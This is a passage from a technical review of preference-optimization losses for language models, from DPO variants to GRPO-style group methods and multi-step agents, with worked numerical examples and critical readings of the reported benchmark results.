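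Under the same formula, the reward is highest at $\rho = e$, about 2.7, and falls beyond that point. Once a trajectory is more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, SquaredPO therefore makes it less likely if it was chosen and more likely if it was rejected.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries of the untrained model:

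| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Chosen summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme drops disappeared. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

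The table is stronger evidence that SquaredPO protects a model from the harm of long training than that it improves the model, because its win rate against the starting model never exceeded 51%. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune SquaredPO, so better results may be possible. They also note that their second condition is necessary for preventing displacement but has not been proven sufficient.

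Im and colleagues try to conserve the total probability of the pair. They add this penalty to length-normalized DPO, giving N-DPO, or to SimPO, giving N-SimPO:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar{\pi}_\theta(y_c) + \bar{\pi}_\theta(y_r)}{\bar{\pi}_{\text{ref}}(y_c) + \bar{\pi}_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)^2$$

A bar marks the geometric mean of a trajectory's token probabilities. The penalty counteracts changes in the two trajectories' combined likelihood, making both more likely if it falls and less likely if it rises. Since the contrastive term still widens the gap between them, the chosen trajectory has to become more likely as the rejected one becomes less likely.

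This penalty can distinguish between results that have the same DPO loss. The next table uses the earlier pair, with reference log-likelihoods of −40 and −42, and assumes that each trajectory has 50 tokens. The DPO loss is 0.241 in every row.

| Trained log-likelihoods (chosen, rejected) | Anchor loss per token | DPO-Positive penalty | N-DPO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45, −60 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.048 |
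| −40, −55 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.014 |
| −35, −50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| −22, −37 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.058 |

The last two columns omit their constant multipliers. The anchor favours the last row, in which the rejected trajectory has become 148 times more likely. DPO-Positive rules out only the first row. N-DPO favours the third row, in which the chosen trajectory has become more likely and the rejected one less likely. However, the sum of two geometric means is not a probability, so keeping it constant does not guarantee that the rest of the distribution stays the same.

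N-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 from DPO's 21.7% to 25.0%, a relative gain of 15%, not the more than 20% claimed in the abstract. It also gained 3.0 points on the seven tests, while DPO lost 3.3. Mistral and OLMo improved on both measures too. Some of the improvement comes from length normalization, which plain DPO lacks, but the penalty added a further gain in an ablation.

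With SimPO, the win rate fell slightly on Mistral and by 1.2 points on Llama, but rose from 5.2% to 8.7% on OLMo. OLMo's average on the seven tests fell 4.8 points below its starting value.

The same study found that likelihood falls very unevenly within an answer. For Llama 3.1 after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in an answer was typically around −10. One such token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the other tokens don't change. N-DPO reduced these extreme falls and left the overall distribution of log-ratios largely unchanged.

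Im and colleagues suggest that this explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while lowering the likelihood of good answers, since most of each answer is barely affected. They attribute the extreme drops in likelihood to unlikely tokens, whose gradients dominate the update, but they overstate how fast those gradients grow, as does *InfoPO*.

### Separate control of the two sides

Anchored preference optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in 2024, asks first whether the chosen trajectories are better than what the model already writes. There is one loss for each answer. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the implicit rewards, they are

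$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_c) - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

APO-zero is for chosen trajectories that are better than the model's own. It makes the chosen trajectory more likely and the rejected one less likely, each according to its own reward. APO-down is for a model that is already better than both trajectories. It deliberately makes the chosen trajectory less likely, which other methods treat as a failure, and makes the rejected one less likely still.

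APO-zero does not prevent displacement at the start, when both rewards are 0 and the two pushes are equal, as in DPO. But each push weakens as its own reward moves away from 0. In the worked pair with log-ratios of −5 and −18 and $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen push is 1.9 times the rejected one, which helps the chosen trajectory recover. However, the developer has to make a single judgement about the whole dataset, although the answer may differ from prompt to prompt.

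Reward calibration, from *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, instead adjusts the ratio of the pushes during training to bring it into the disentanglement band. A fixed ratio would not work because the band varies from pair to pair. In the example used for the anchor weights, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. If the chosen trajectory had the larger gradient, the band would run from 0.56 to 0.8, and a ratio of 1.5 would make the rejected trajectory rise three and a half times as fast as under DPO.

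Finding the band exactly takes the same extra computation for every pair as normalizing the two gradients. Estimates that take less computation lose the guarantee.

### Pairs that are hard to separate

Filtering by CHES score also discards whatever the removed pairs could have taught. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep difficult pairs but stop computing gradients on them. Their method, ComPO, first runs DPO on the clear pairs. It then treats each small batch of the others as follows:

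1. Add a small random change to the weights of the model's output layer, and repeat this for 1,600 or more different changes.
2. Count a change as a success if it makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely on average.
3. Add up the successful changes, subtract the unsuccessful ones, and set the small entries of the result to zero.
4. Take a step in that direction, but only if more than 20% of the changes succeeded.

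This is a zeroth-order method because it uses only comparisons of likelihoods and no derivatives. "Difficult" means that the reference model's log-likelihoods for the two answers differ by at most 3. Two quite different answers can easily meet this condition.

For small random changes, ComPO's share of successes equals the angle between the chosen and rejected gradients divided by 360 degrees, so it is 25% when the gradients are perpendicular and lower when they are more closely aligned. The 20% threshold corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, or a cosine similarity of 0.31, so ComPO skips the batches whose gradients are most entangled. For the other batches, the average direction before ComPO removes small entries is the difference between the two normalized gradients. Yuan and colleagues proposed this update but did not test it.

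Chen and colleagues also prove that the basic version of ComPO converges, but the proof assumes a hidden objective that agrees with every comparison. No such objective can exist for a model that can reach three particular states, so the evidence for ComPO is experimental. Suppose the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods are −40 and −42 in state A, −39 and −41 in B, and −38.5 and −41.5 in C. Moving from A to either B or C raises both likelihoods, so A can't be ranked against either, and all three states must have the same objective value. But C beats B because its chosen likelihood is higher and its rejected likelihood is lower, so their objective values must differ.

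Using only 100 difficult pairs, ComPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.6% with DPO to 35.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 24.1% to 26.2% for Mistral 7B Instruct. Mistral's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, which Chen and colleagues suggest may be due to shorter answers. Adding ComPO to finished SimPO models raised the win rate by 0.8 to 2.1 points. In a check on individual pairs, chosen log-likelihoods rose or stayed the same and rejected ones fell or stayed the same, but the changes were tiny, for example from −46.76 to −46.73.

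The main drawback is computing time. Testing 600 changes took 50 seconds for Mistral on 30 A40 processors, so 100 steps with 1,600 changes each would take nearly four hours, or about 110 processor-hours. Memory use is modest, at around 23 gigabytes per processor for Llama 3 8B, since the method updates only about 1% of the output layer's weights.

### What developers adopted

Published accounts of large training runs mostly describe smaller changes. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes adding an anchor on the chosen answers to DPO, with a coefficient of 0.2, and excluding formatting tokens, such as those that mark the end of an answer, from the loss for both answers. When these tokens were included, some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta's researchers suspected that the loss pushed the probability of the same tokens both up and down, which is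 the conflict expected from entanglement when answers share tokens. Excluding the tokens has almost no downside.

Tülu 3 compared several preference losses and chose length-normalized DPO. Olmo 3 kept that loss and focused on its pairs of strong and weak answers. SmolLM3 used similar pairs with the APO-zero loss, but the model became worse at handling long texts. Its developers attributed this partly to the short training examples at this stage. They recovered much of the lost ability by averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint.

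Experienced teams found these choices workable, but each team changed many things at once, so the choices are weak evidence about any single remedy. All four reports also predate SLIME, SquaredPO, N-DPO and DPO with penalization.

### Does a higher chosen likelihood mean a better model?

Most of these remedies are based on the assumption that a model stays good if the chosen trajectory remains likely. The mathematics experiment supports this, since the anchor that stopped the fall in likelihood also raised accuracy by 11 points. The refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues supports it too, since an anchor prevented DPO from making models more compliant with unsafe requests. In both cases, most of the outputs that could gain the probability lost by a good answer were bad.

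On open-ended instructions the link is much weaker. Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Base with three strengths of their margin:

| $\lambda$ | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.1% | 14.6% | 1,751 |
| 0.2 | 16.6% | 15.0% | 1,726 |
| 1.0 | 20.9% | 14.9% | 1,351 |

The chosen log-likelihood fell fastest at $\lambda = 1$, the setting with the best length-controlled score. The formula alone suggests that a larger $\lambda$ would slow the fall, because it strengthens the reward for a likely chosen trajectory. The win rate without length correction hardly changed, so the steep fall accompanied shorter answers of similar appeal, with no visible damage.

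Keeping the chosen log-likelihood from falling does not always produce a better model. CPO's anchor raised it in the runs of Yuan and colleagues, but in Meng and colleagues' comparison CPO's length-controlled win rate was below DPO's in all four settings, for example 28.9% against 40.3% on Llama 3 8B Instruct. SquaredPO reduced displacement in the first pass but beat DPO only when DPO had trained for too long. Olmo 3's developers found that further SFT on the chosen answers made their model worse, while DPO on the same answers paired with weaker ones improved it.

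The quality of the chosen answers explains much of this disagreement. Making them more likely helps if they are better than what the model would otherwise write and hurts if they are worse. The number of acceptable alternatives also matters.

The total log-likelihood also doesn't show how the change is distributed across tokens. When a 200-token answer loses 10 units, every token may have lost 0.05 and become slightly less likely, or one token may have lost all 10 and become far less likely. That one token could be a harmless choice of phrase or the digit that made a calculation correct. Checking which token fell and what the model now writes in its place would show whether the loss matters for that answer, which the training loss and the average likelihood cannot show.

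## How does the method extend to groups of trajectories and multi-step agents?

If developers sample five answers to a prompt and train only on the best and the worst, they discard three that they have already generated and scored. Even more answers go unused in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker can easily score many samples. Methods for these tasks therefore train on the whole group.

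### Group relative policy optimization

The best-known of them is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced as a cheaper form of PPO. The model generates a group of trajectories for one prompt, and each trajectory receives an advantage, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For four trajectories with rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.38, so the advantages are 1.43, 0.39, −0.65 and −1.17. Training makes the first two trajectories more likely and the last two less likely. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

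GRPO multiplies the advantage by a ratio for each token, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the samples. Clipping limits each update. In a good trajectory, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once its ratio exceeds 1.2 (a common setting), and in a bad trajectory, it stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below 0.8. The model then generates new samples, and all ratios start again from 1. The original loss also includes a KL penalty toward a reference model.

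With rewards of only 1 and 0, this becomes a comparison between correct and incorrect trajectories. Let $p$ be the share of correct trajectories in a group of $K$, and let $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_r$ be the average log-likelihood gradients of the correct and the incorrect ones. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a correct trajectory has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and an incorrect one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Ignoring clipping and the averaging over tokens, the update is

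$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i A_i\, g_i = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(\bar g_c - \bar g_r\right)$$

The difference between the two averages equals the average of $g_c - g_r$ over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect trajectory. The difference $g_c - g_r$ is the bracketed term in the DPO gradient. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, without clipping, GRPO and DPO use the same pairwise gradients and differ only in the positive weights they assign to them.

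### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) go further in *It Takes Two*, whose subtitle is "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". This is almost literally true for a single prompt at the first update. If DPO uses the model that generated the samples as its reference, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and the average update over all pairs has exactly the same direction as the formula above.

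After that, DPO's weight shrinks as the likelihood gap grows, whereas GRPO's weight depends on the share of correct answers and stays the same until clipping removes it. GRPO also weights prompts differently, giving a prompt 0.5 when half its samples are correct but 0.22 when 5% are. Unlike offline DPO, GRPO keeps generating new samples.

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, object that the definition of a contrastive loss used by Wu and colleagues is too broad, because it covers any method that pushes good and bad outcomes in opposite directions and does not single out a particular loss.

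*It Takes Two* reduces the group from 16 samples to two in its main experiment. A group of two makes sense if its only purpose is to supply contrasts, even though two samples seem far too few for normalizing rewards. Wu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. Some individual losses were larger. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% on the AMC 2023 competition problems with groups of two, compared with 69.7% with groups of 16.

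This is evidence that large groups are often unnecessary, but it doesn't show that GRPO works because of contrast rather than a good estimate of the advantage. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. In a group of two, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 if the other answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average advantage is $1-p$. For an incorrect answer, the average is $-p$. As Wu and colleagues prove, these averages are the same as the advantages computed from the exact value of $p$, without dividing by the standard deviation. Both explanations therefore predict that groups of two can work, with more noise in each group.

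Hard questions need more samples under either explanation. At a success rate of 5%, two samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer only 9.5% of the time, while 16 samples include both 56% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends larger groups when the success rate is below 10%, without giving data. Splitting the 16 samples into eight pairs would still give at least one mixed pair 55% of the time, so the total number of samples matters more than how they are grouped. In the main experiment, however, the runs with groups of two had only an eighth as many samples.

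### ReNCE

ReNCE, which stands for learning to reason by noise contrastive estimation, builds the contrast into the loss. The model generates $K$ trajectories, and those with the highest reward in the group become positives. All others become negatives, even if their rewards are fairly high. Each trajectory gets a score:

$$s(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha\left(r_{\max} - r(y)\right)$$

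Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the group, and $r_{\max}$ is the group's best reward. The second term is a target margin that grows as a trajectory's reward falls further below $r_{\max}$, like the raw offset in ODPO. This term raises the scores of bad trajectories, so training has to lower their likelihoods further to get the same result.

The objective compares each positive with all the negatives through a softmax. With $\mathcal P$ for the positives and $\mathcal N$ for the negatives, training maximizes

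$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal P} \log \frac{e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(y)} + \sum_{y' \in \mathcal N} e^{s(y')}} \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

The KL term keeps each round of updates close to the model that generated the samples. With one positive and one negative, the first term is $\log\sigma(z - \alpha d)$, where $d$ is the reward difference, so ReNCE becomes ODPO with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the reference model.

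At the first update, all log-ratios are zero and only the margins distinguish the scores. In the group with rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the margins are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 when $\alpha$ is 1. Their exponentials are 1, 1.49, 2.23 and 2.72, which sum to 7.44. Dividing each by the sum gives the softmax weights:

| Reward | Weight, no margin | Weight, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Weight, $\alpha = 1$ | GRPO advantage |
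|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | +1.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | +0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.37 | −1.17 |

The upward push on the positive is $\beta$ times one minus its weight, so with $\alpha = 1$ the margin raises this push from 0.75$\beta$ to 0.87$\beta$. Each negative gets a downward push of $\beta$ times its own weight, and with the margin the worst trajectory gets almost twice as much as the second-best. In the second row, GRPO makes the trajectory with reward 0.6 more likely, while ReNCE makes it less likely because a better one exists.

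Zhang and Stratos trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems, with eight samples per prompt and $\alpha = 0.5$. They dropped prompts for which more than half the samples were positives. Averaged over six benchmarks, ReNCE scored 63.0%, GRPO 60.3%, and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, 61.8%. A version of DPO that regularly generated new pairs scored 57.8%. Over repeated evaluations, the reported standard deviations of these averages were between 6.6 and 9.6 points, so ReNCE's lead over DAPO may be due to chance.

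The margin contributed almost nothing, since ReNCE without it scored 62.9%. This is because the margins hardly varied. A correct answer in the required format earned 1, a wrong answer in that format earned 0.1, and everything else earned 0, so the negatives in any group with a correct answer had margins of 0.9 or 1. In a group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones in the right format, the margin raises the initial gradient on the correct answer only from 0.875$\beta$ to 0.917$\beta$. A fair test of the margin would need graded rewards.

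A constant margin of 1 did worse, at 61.2%. It differs from the reward-based margin mainly in groups with no correct answer, where the algorithm as written treats a wrong answer in the right format as a positive. In those cases, the reward-based margin is only 0.1, while the constant margin rewards formatting as strongly as correctness. This could explain part of the drop, if the drop is real.

Filtering out easy prompts mattered far more. When Zhang and Stratos removed only the prompts with almost no contrast, ReNCE fell to 58.9%, below GRPO, while DAPO hardly changed. The form of the comparison also seemed to matter. Without the margin but with the filter, the group softmax scored 62.9%, while averaging over all pairs and using one random pair per group both scored 60.2%. Adding the other positives to the denominator, which makes correct answers compete with one another, gave 60.6%. At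 the first update, the softmax and the average over pairs push the model in the same direction for each prompt, so any real difference between them must develop over the 16 updates that follow each round of sampling.

### Classification and InfoNCE losses

Several other methods from 2026 also replace GRPO's fixed weights with weights that depend on the current likelihoods. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) introduces ConSPO, which scores each trajectory by its average log-likelihood per token, $\bar s$. It uses InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss that picks out one positive among many negatives through a softmax, as ReNCE does:

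$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal P} \tau\log\frac{e^{(\bar s(y)-m)/\tau}}{e^{(\bar s(y)-m)/\tau} + \sum_{y' \in \mathcal N} e^{\bar s(y')/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss concentrates on the most likely negatives. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and two wrong answers have average log-likelihoods of −0.8 and −1.3, the first is pushed down 2.7 times as hard as the second, whereas GRPO weights them equally. The target margin $m$ starts at zero and grows during training, so that correct answers with only a small lead are still pushed up. With one positive and one negative, ConSPO is SimPO with $\beta = 1/\tau$, and $m$ corresponds to $\gamma/\beta$.

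Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards as Labels*, treat the task as classification. Their method, REAL, uses the average log-ratio per token, measured against the model that generated the samples. The loss compares each side with a fixed score of zero:

$$\mathcal L = \log\left(1 + \sum_{\mathcal P} e^{-\bar s/\tau}\right) + \log\left(1 + \sum_{\mathcal N} e^{\bar s/\tau}\right)$$

The fixed score of zero is meant to discourage likelihood displacement. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and the group has one positive and one negative. If the positive scores −0.2 and the negative −0.6, the loss is 1.18. If they score 0.2 and −0.2, the gap is the same but the loss is 1.03, so the loss favours the result without displacement. Displacement can still happen, because the loss starts at 1.39 and falls in both cases. The zero point also moves with each new round of sampling, because log-ratios are then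 measured from the latest model, which leaves out earlier falls in likelihood.

REAL could also encourage displacement on hard questions, because when most answers are wrong, its first update pushes the wrong answers down more in total than it pushes the correct ones up. The total upward push on $P$ positives is $P/(1+P)$ divided by $\tau$, and the total downward push on $N$ negatives is $N/(1+N)$ divided by $\tau$. With one correct answer among eight, these totals are $0.5/\tau$ and $0.875/\tau$. GRPO, ReNCE and ConSPO keep the two totals equal.

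*CLIPO* (2026) compares the trajectories' hidden embeddings instead of their likelihoods and adds the result to the reward, so it can work on top of GRPO or its variants. The table gives average accuracies on reasoning benchmarks, and the benchmarks differ from row to row.

| Method | GRPO | Best other baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | 43.1% | 51.9% (GSPO) | 52.6% |
| ConSPO | 40.0% | 42.8% (SAPO) | 44.4% |
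| ReNCE | 60.3% | 61.8% (DAPO) | 63.0% |
| GRPO with CLIPO | 62.1% | 62.8% (DAPO) | 63.3% |

All four methods beat plain GRPO, but they lead the strongest baseline by between 0.4 and 1.6 points. The REAL and ConSPO rows are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, REAL beat GSPO, a GRPO variant that uses one ratio per trajectory instead of one per token, by 1.7%. Adding CLIPO to DAPO raised the average by only 0.13 points.

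Zhai and colleagues' explanation for REAL's gain is also doubtful. They argue that GRPO pushes too weakly on unlikely tokens in correct answers and too strongly on likely tokens in incorrect ones, because its gradient grows with the probability ratio. But in their own measurements, the push was normal for about 94% of tokens. Only 0.2% of tokens in correct answers had a clearly weakened push, averaging 0.69 times the normal size, and 0.3% of tokens in incorrect answers had a clearly stronger one, averaging 1.36 times. A few extreme tokens can still destabilize training, but they seem unlikely to explain REAL's 9.5-point lead over GRPO.

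### Correct answers that lose likelihood under GRPO

GRPO pushes up the likelihood of high-reward answers and pushes down that of low-reward answers with equal total strength, as DPO does, so the same gradient entanglement can occur. Deng, Ren and colleagues looked for this effect in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025). For each question, they sampled eight answers, applied a single GRPO update, measured how the log-likelihood of the correct answers changed, and reset the model before the next question.

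For many questions, the likelihood of the correct answers barely rose, and for a significant share of the questions given to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it fell. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. The samples came from the model itself, so on-policy data alone doesn't prevent it. When the researchers stopped pushing down the likelihood of incorrect answers, the likelihood of most of the affected correct answers rose several times as much.

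The smallest gains came on questions where a wrong answer was nearly right. In one question, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly and sets up the right comparison, but leaves out 29 when counting and gets eight instead of nine. GRPO lowers the likelihood of every token in the wrong answer, including the correct steps it shares with the right answer.

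Training on correct answers alone, with no downward push on wrong ones, scored lower than GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaging 39.8% against 41.1% over five benchmarks. Deng and colleagues keep the push but weaken it on selected tokens. They give each token in a wrong answer a score, NTHR, which sums the similarity between its hidden embedding and those of tokens in the correct answers, weighted by how similar the model's prediction errors are. NTHR extends the idea behind CHES from whole answers to single tokens. Tokens that score above a threshold receive a smaller penalty. In the paper's example, these are often words such as "prime" and "intersection".

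This raised the likelihood of correct answers more consistently than sparing random tokens did. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five training runs, but small benchmarks strongly influence these averages. In the run with the largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, scores rose by 12.5 points on AMC and by 3.3 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. Scores fell by 1.0 point on MATH-500 and by 3.1 on the Olympiad set, which are both larger.

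### What counts as the trajectory of an agent

An agent's trajectory alternates between actions, such as search queries or mouse clicks, and observations, such as web pages or screenshots. The model chooses only the actions, so the log-likelihood sums over those:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The history $h_t$ contains the instruction and the earlier actions and observations. If a search agent writes a 10-token query and receives a 2,000-token page, including the page in the loss would mostly train the model to predict web pages. Developers therefore mask observation tokens out of the loss but leave them in the context.

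Masking doesn't remove displacement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis of GRPO to agents that use tools. Its theorem shows that correct actions gain little probability or become less likely when incorrect responses resemble correct ones, or when the model already assigns low probability to the incorrect responses.

Agents meet the first condition easily because all attempts at a task start from the same state. Suppose a success and a failure share their first three actions and observations. If the loss sums log-likelihoods, the upward and downward pushes on those actions cancel. If it averages them over actions, the pushes cancel only when the trajectories are equally long. If the success has 10 actions and the failure has 30, each shared action gets a net push of 1/10 − 1/30, or about +0.07. If the success has 30 and the failure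 has 10, the net push is about −0.07, and training makes a correct opening less likely.

After the two trajectories separate, training applies each one's final reward to all of its later steps. If a failed attempt contains one bad click at step four and 26 sensible attempts to recover, training makes all of them less likely. It also makes ten pointless clicks more likely if they were part of a successful attempt.

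### ETO and DMPO

Despite this, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), from 2024, applies DPO to whole agent trajectories. Developers first fine-tune the agent on expert demonstrations. The agent then attempts the same tasks, and each failed trajectory is paired with a successful one as the rejected example. After DPO training on these pairs, the agent explores again, so the failures stay close to its current behaviour. ETO improved on fine-tuning alone in simulated online shopping, science experiments and household tasks.

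Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), also from 2024, starts from the problem that DPO's derivation does not carry over directly to tasks with several steps. In DPO, the constant $Z(x)$ cancels because both trajectories answer the same prompt. In a task with several steps, each state has its own constant, and the two trajectories pass through different states. If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, the constants still cancel along each trajectory, except for the one at the shared starting state, but they may not cancel if the environment responds randomly.

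DMPO changes the constraint in the RLHF objective so that it covers the states an agent visits as well as its actions, and normalizes for length. The resulting loss looks like DPO with a weight on each action's log-ratio:

$$w(t, T) = \frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

Here $t$ counts the actions from zero, $T$ is the total, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, not a target margin. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten actions, the first action has a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 0.15. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, all weights approach 1 and the loss becomes ordinary DPO. DMPO outperformed earlier methods on agent benchmarks like those used for ETO. This weighting suits tasks in which an early mistake decides the outcome, but it would give too little weight to a fatal error in the last step.

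### Length-aware contrast for GUI agents

Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success and Failure*, use the course of each attempt to decide how strongly to push on it. Their method, LACL-GUI, trains agents that operate a graphical user interface (GUI) from screenshots. It takes REAL's loss and adjusts the scores within each side:

- For a success, it adds 0.03 times the difference between the number of steps and the group's weighted average. Shorter successes then have lower scores and get a stronger upward push.
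- For a failure, it finds the point where the screenshots stop resembling those of the shortest known success. It then adds 0.03 times the difference between the number of steps after that point and the group's average.

Suppose two attempts succeed in 8 and 20 steps. At the first update with $\tau = 1$, REAL gives each an upward push of 0.33, while LACL-GUI gives the short one 0.39 and the long one 0.28. For two failed 30-step attempts that leave the successful path after 5 and 25 steps, LACL-GUI's downward pushes are 0.44 and 0.24. Gu and colleagues prove that the adjustments leave the value of the loss unchanged to first order. The method works because the adjustments do change the pushes to first order.

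The rule for failures doesn't always measure how close an attempt came to success. The failure that followed the successful path for 25 steps is counted as having six erroneous steps under the paper's formula. An attempt that goes wrong after two steps and stops after five is counted as having four, so it gets a smaller penalty than the one that nearly succeeded.

The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications, with eight attempts per task and at most 50 steps per attempt:

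| Success rate | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 42.7% |
| GRPO | 42.2% | 47.2% |
| REAL | 43.0% | 47.3% |
| LACL-GUI | 44.5% | 50.0% |

On tasks where the methods had the same outcome, LACL-GUI also needed fewer steps to succeed than REAL, averaging 8.2 against 9.1. The gain in success rate is less certain. Gu and colleagues selected 222 tasks "for training and evaluation" and reported the checkpoint that did best in evaluation, so the results are weak evidence of performance on new tasks. The lead of 2.7 points over REAL amounts to about six of the 222 tasks. Most of the improvement on the 8B model came from the surrounding system, which includes parallel data collection and a store of past successes. That system had already raised the success rate with GRPO from 42.7% to 47.2%.

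### Whole trajectories or single steps

Step-level contrast compares two actions taken from the same state. Because the actions share a history, there is no need to assign credit to earlier steps, the constant $Z$ cancels exactly, and the loss applies to the decision that differed. However, it is hard to know which action was better, because most tasks give a reward only at the end.

One way to compare actions is to continue from each one several times and count the successes. A 20-step task with two actions per step and eight continuations per action requires 320 continuations, compared with eight complete attempts for a group loss. Even then, the estimated success rate for an action that leads to success half the time has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so only large differences between actions would be clear. The developer must also be able to return the environment to an earlier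 state, which is easy for a text game but hard for a live website. Alternatives include hand-written milestones and separate models that estimate progress, but Gu and colleagues point out that these need task-specific supervision or additional models.

Whole-trajectory contrast avoids these drawbacks and uses the most reliable signal, the final outcome, but it spreads the credit over every action. It works best when attempts are short or when the group is large enough for useful and useless actions to appear in both successes and failures. LACL-GUI falls between the two approaches. It finds the step where a failed attempt left the successful path, but uses that step only to decide how strongly to penalize the whole attempt, so it also penalizes the correct steps before the mistake. Masking those steps would need no further sampling and would resemble NTHR, which weakens the penalty on correct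 tokens in a wrong proof.
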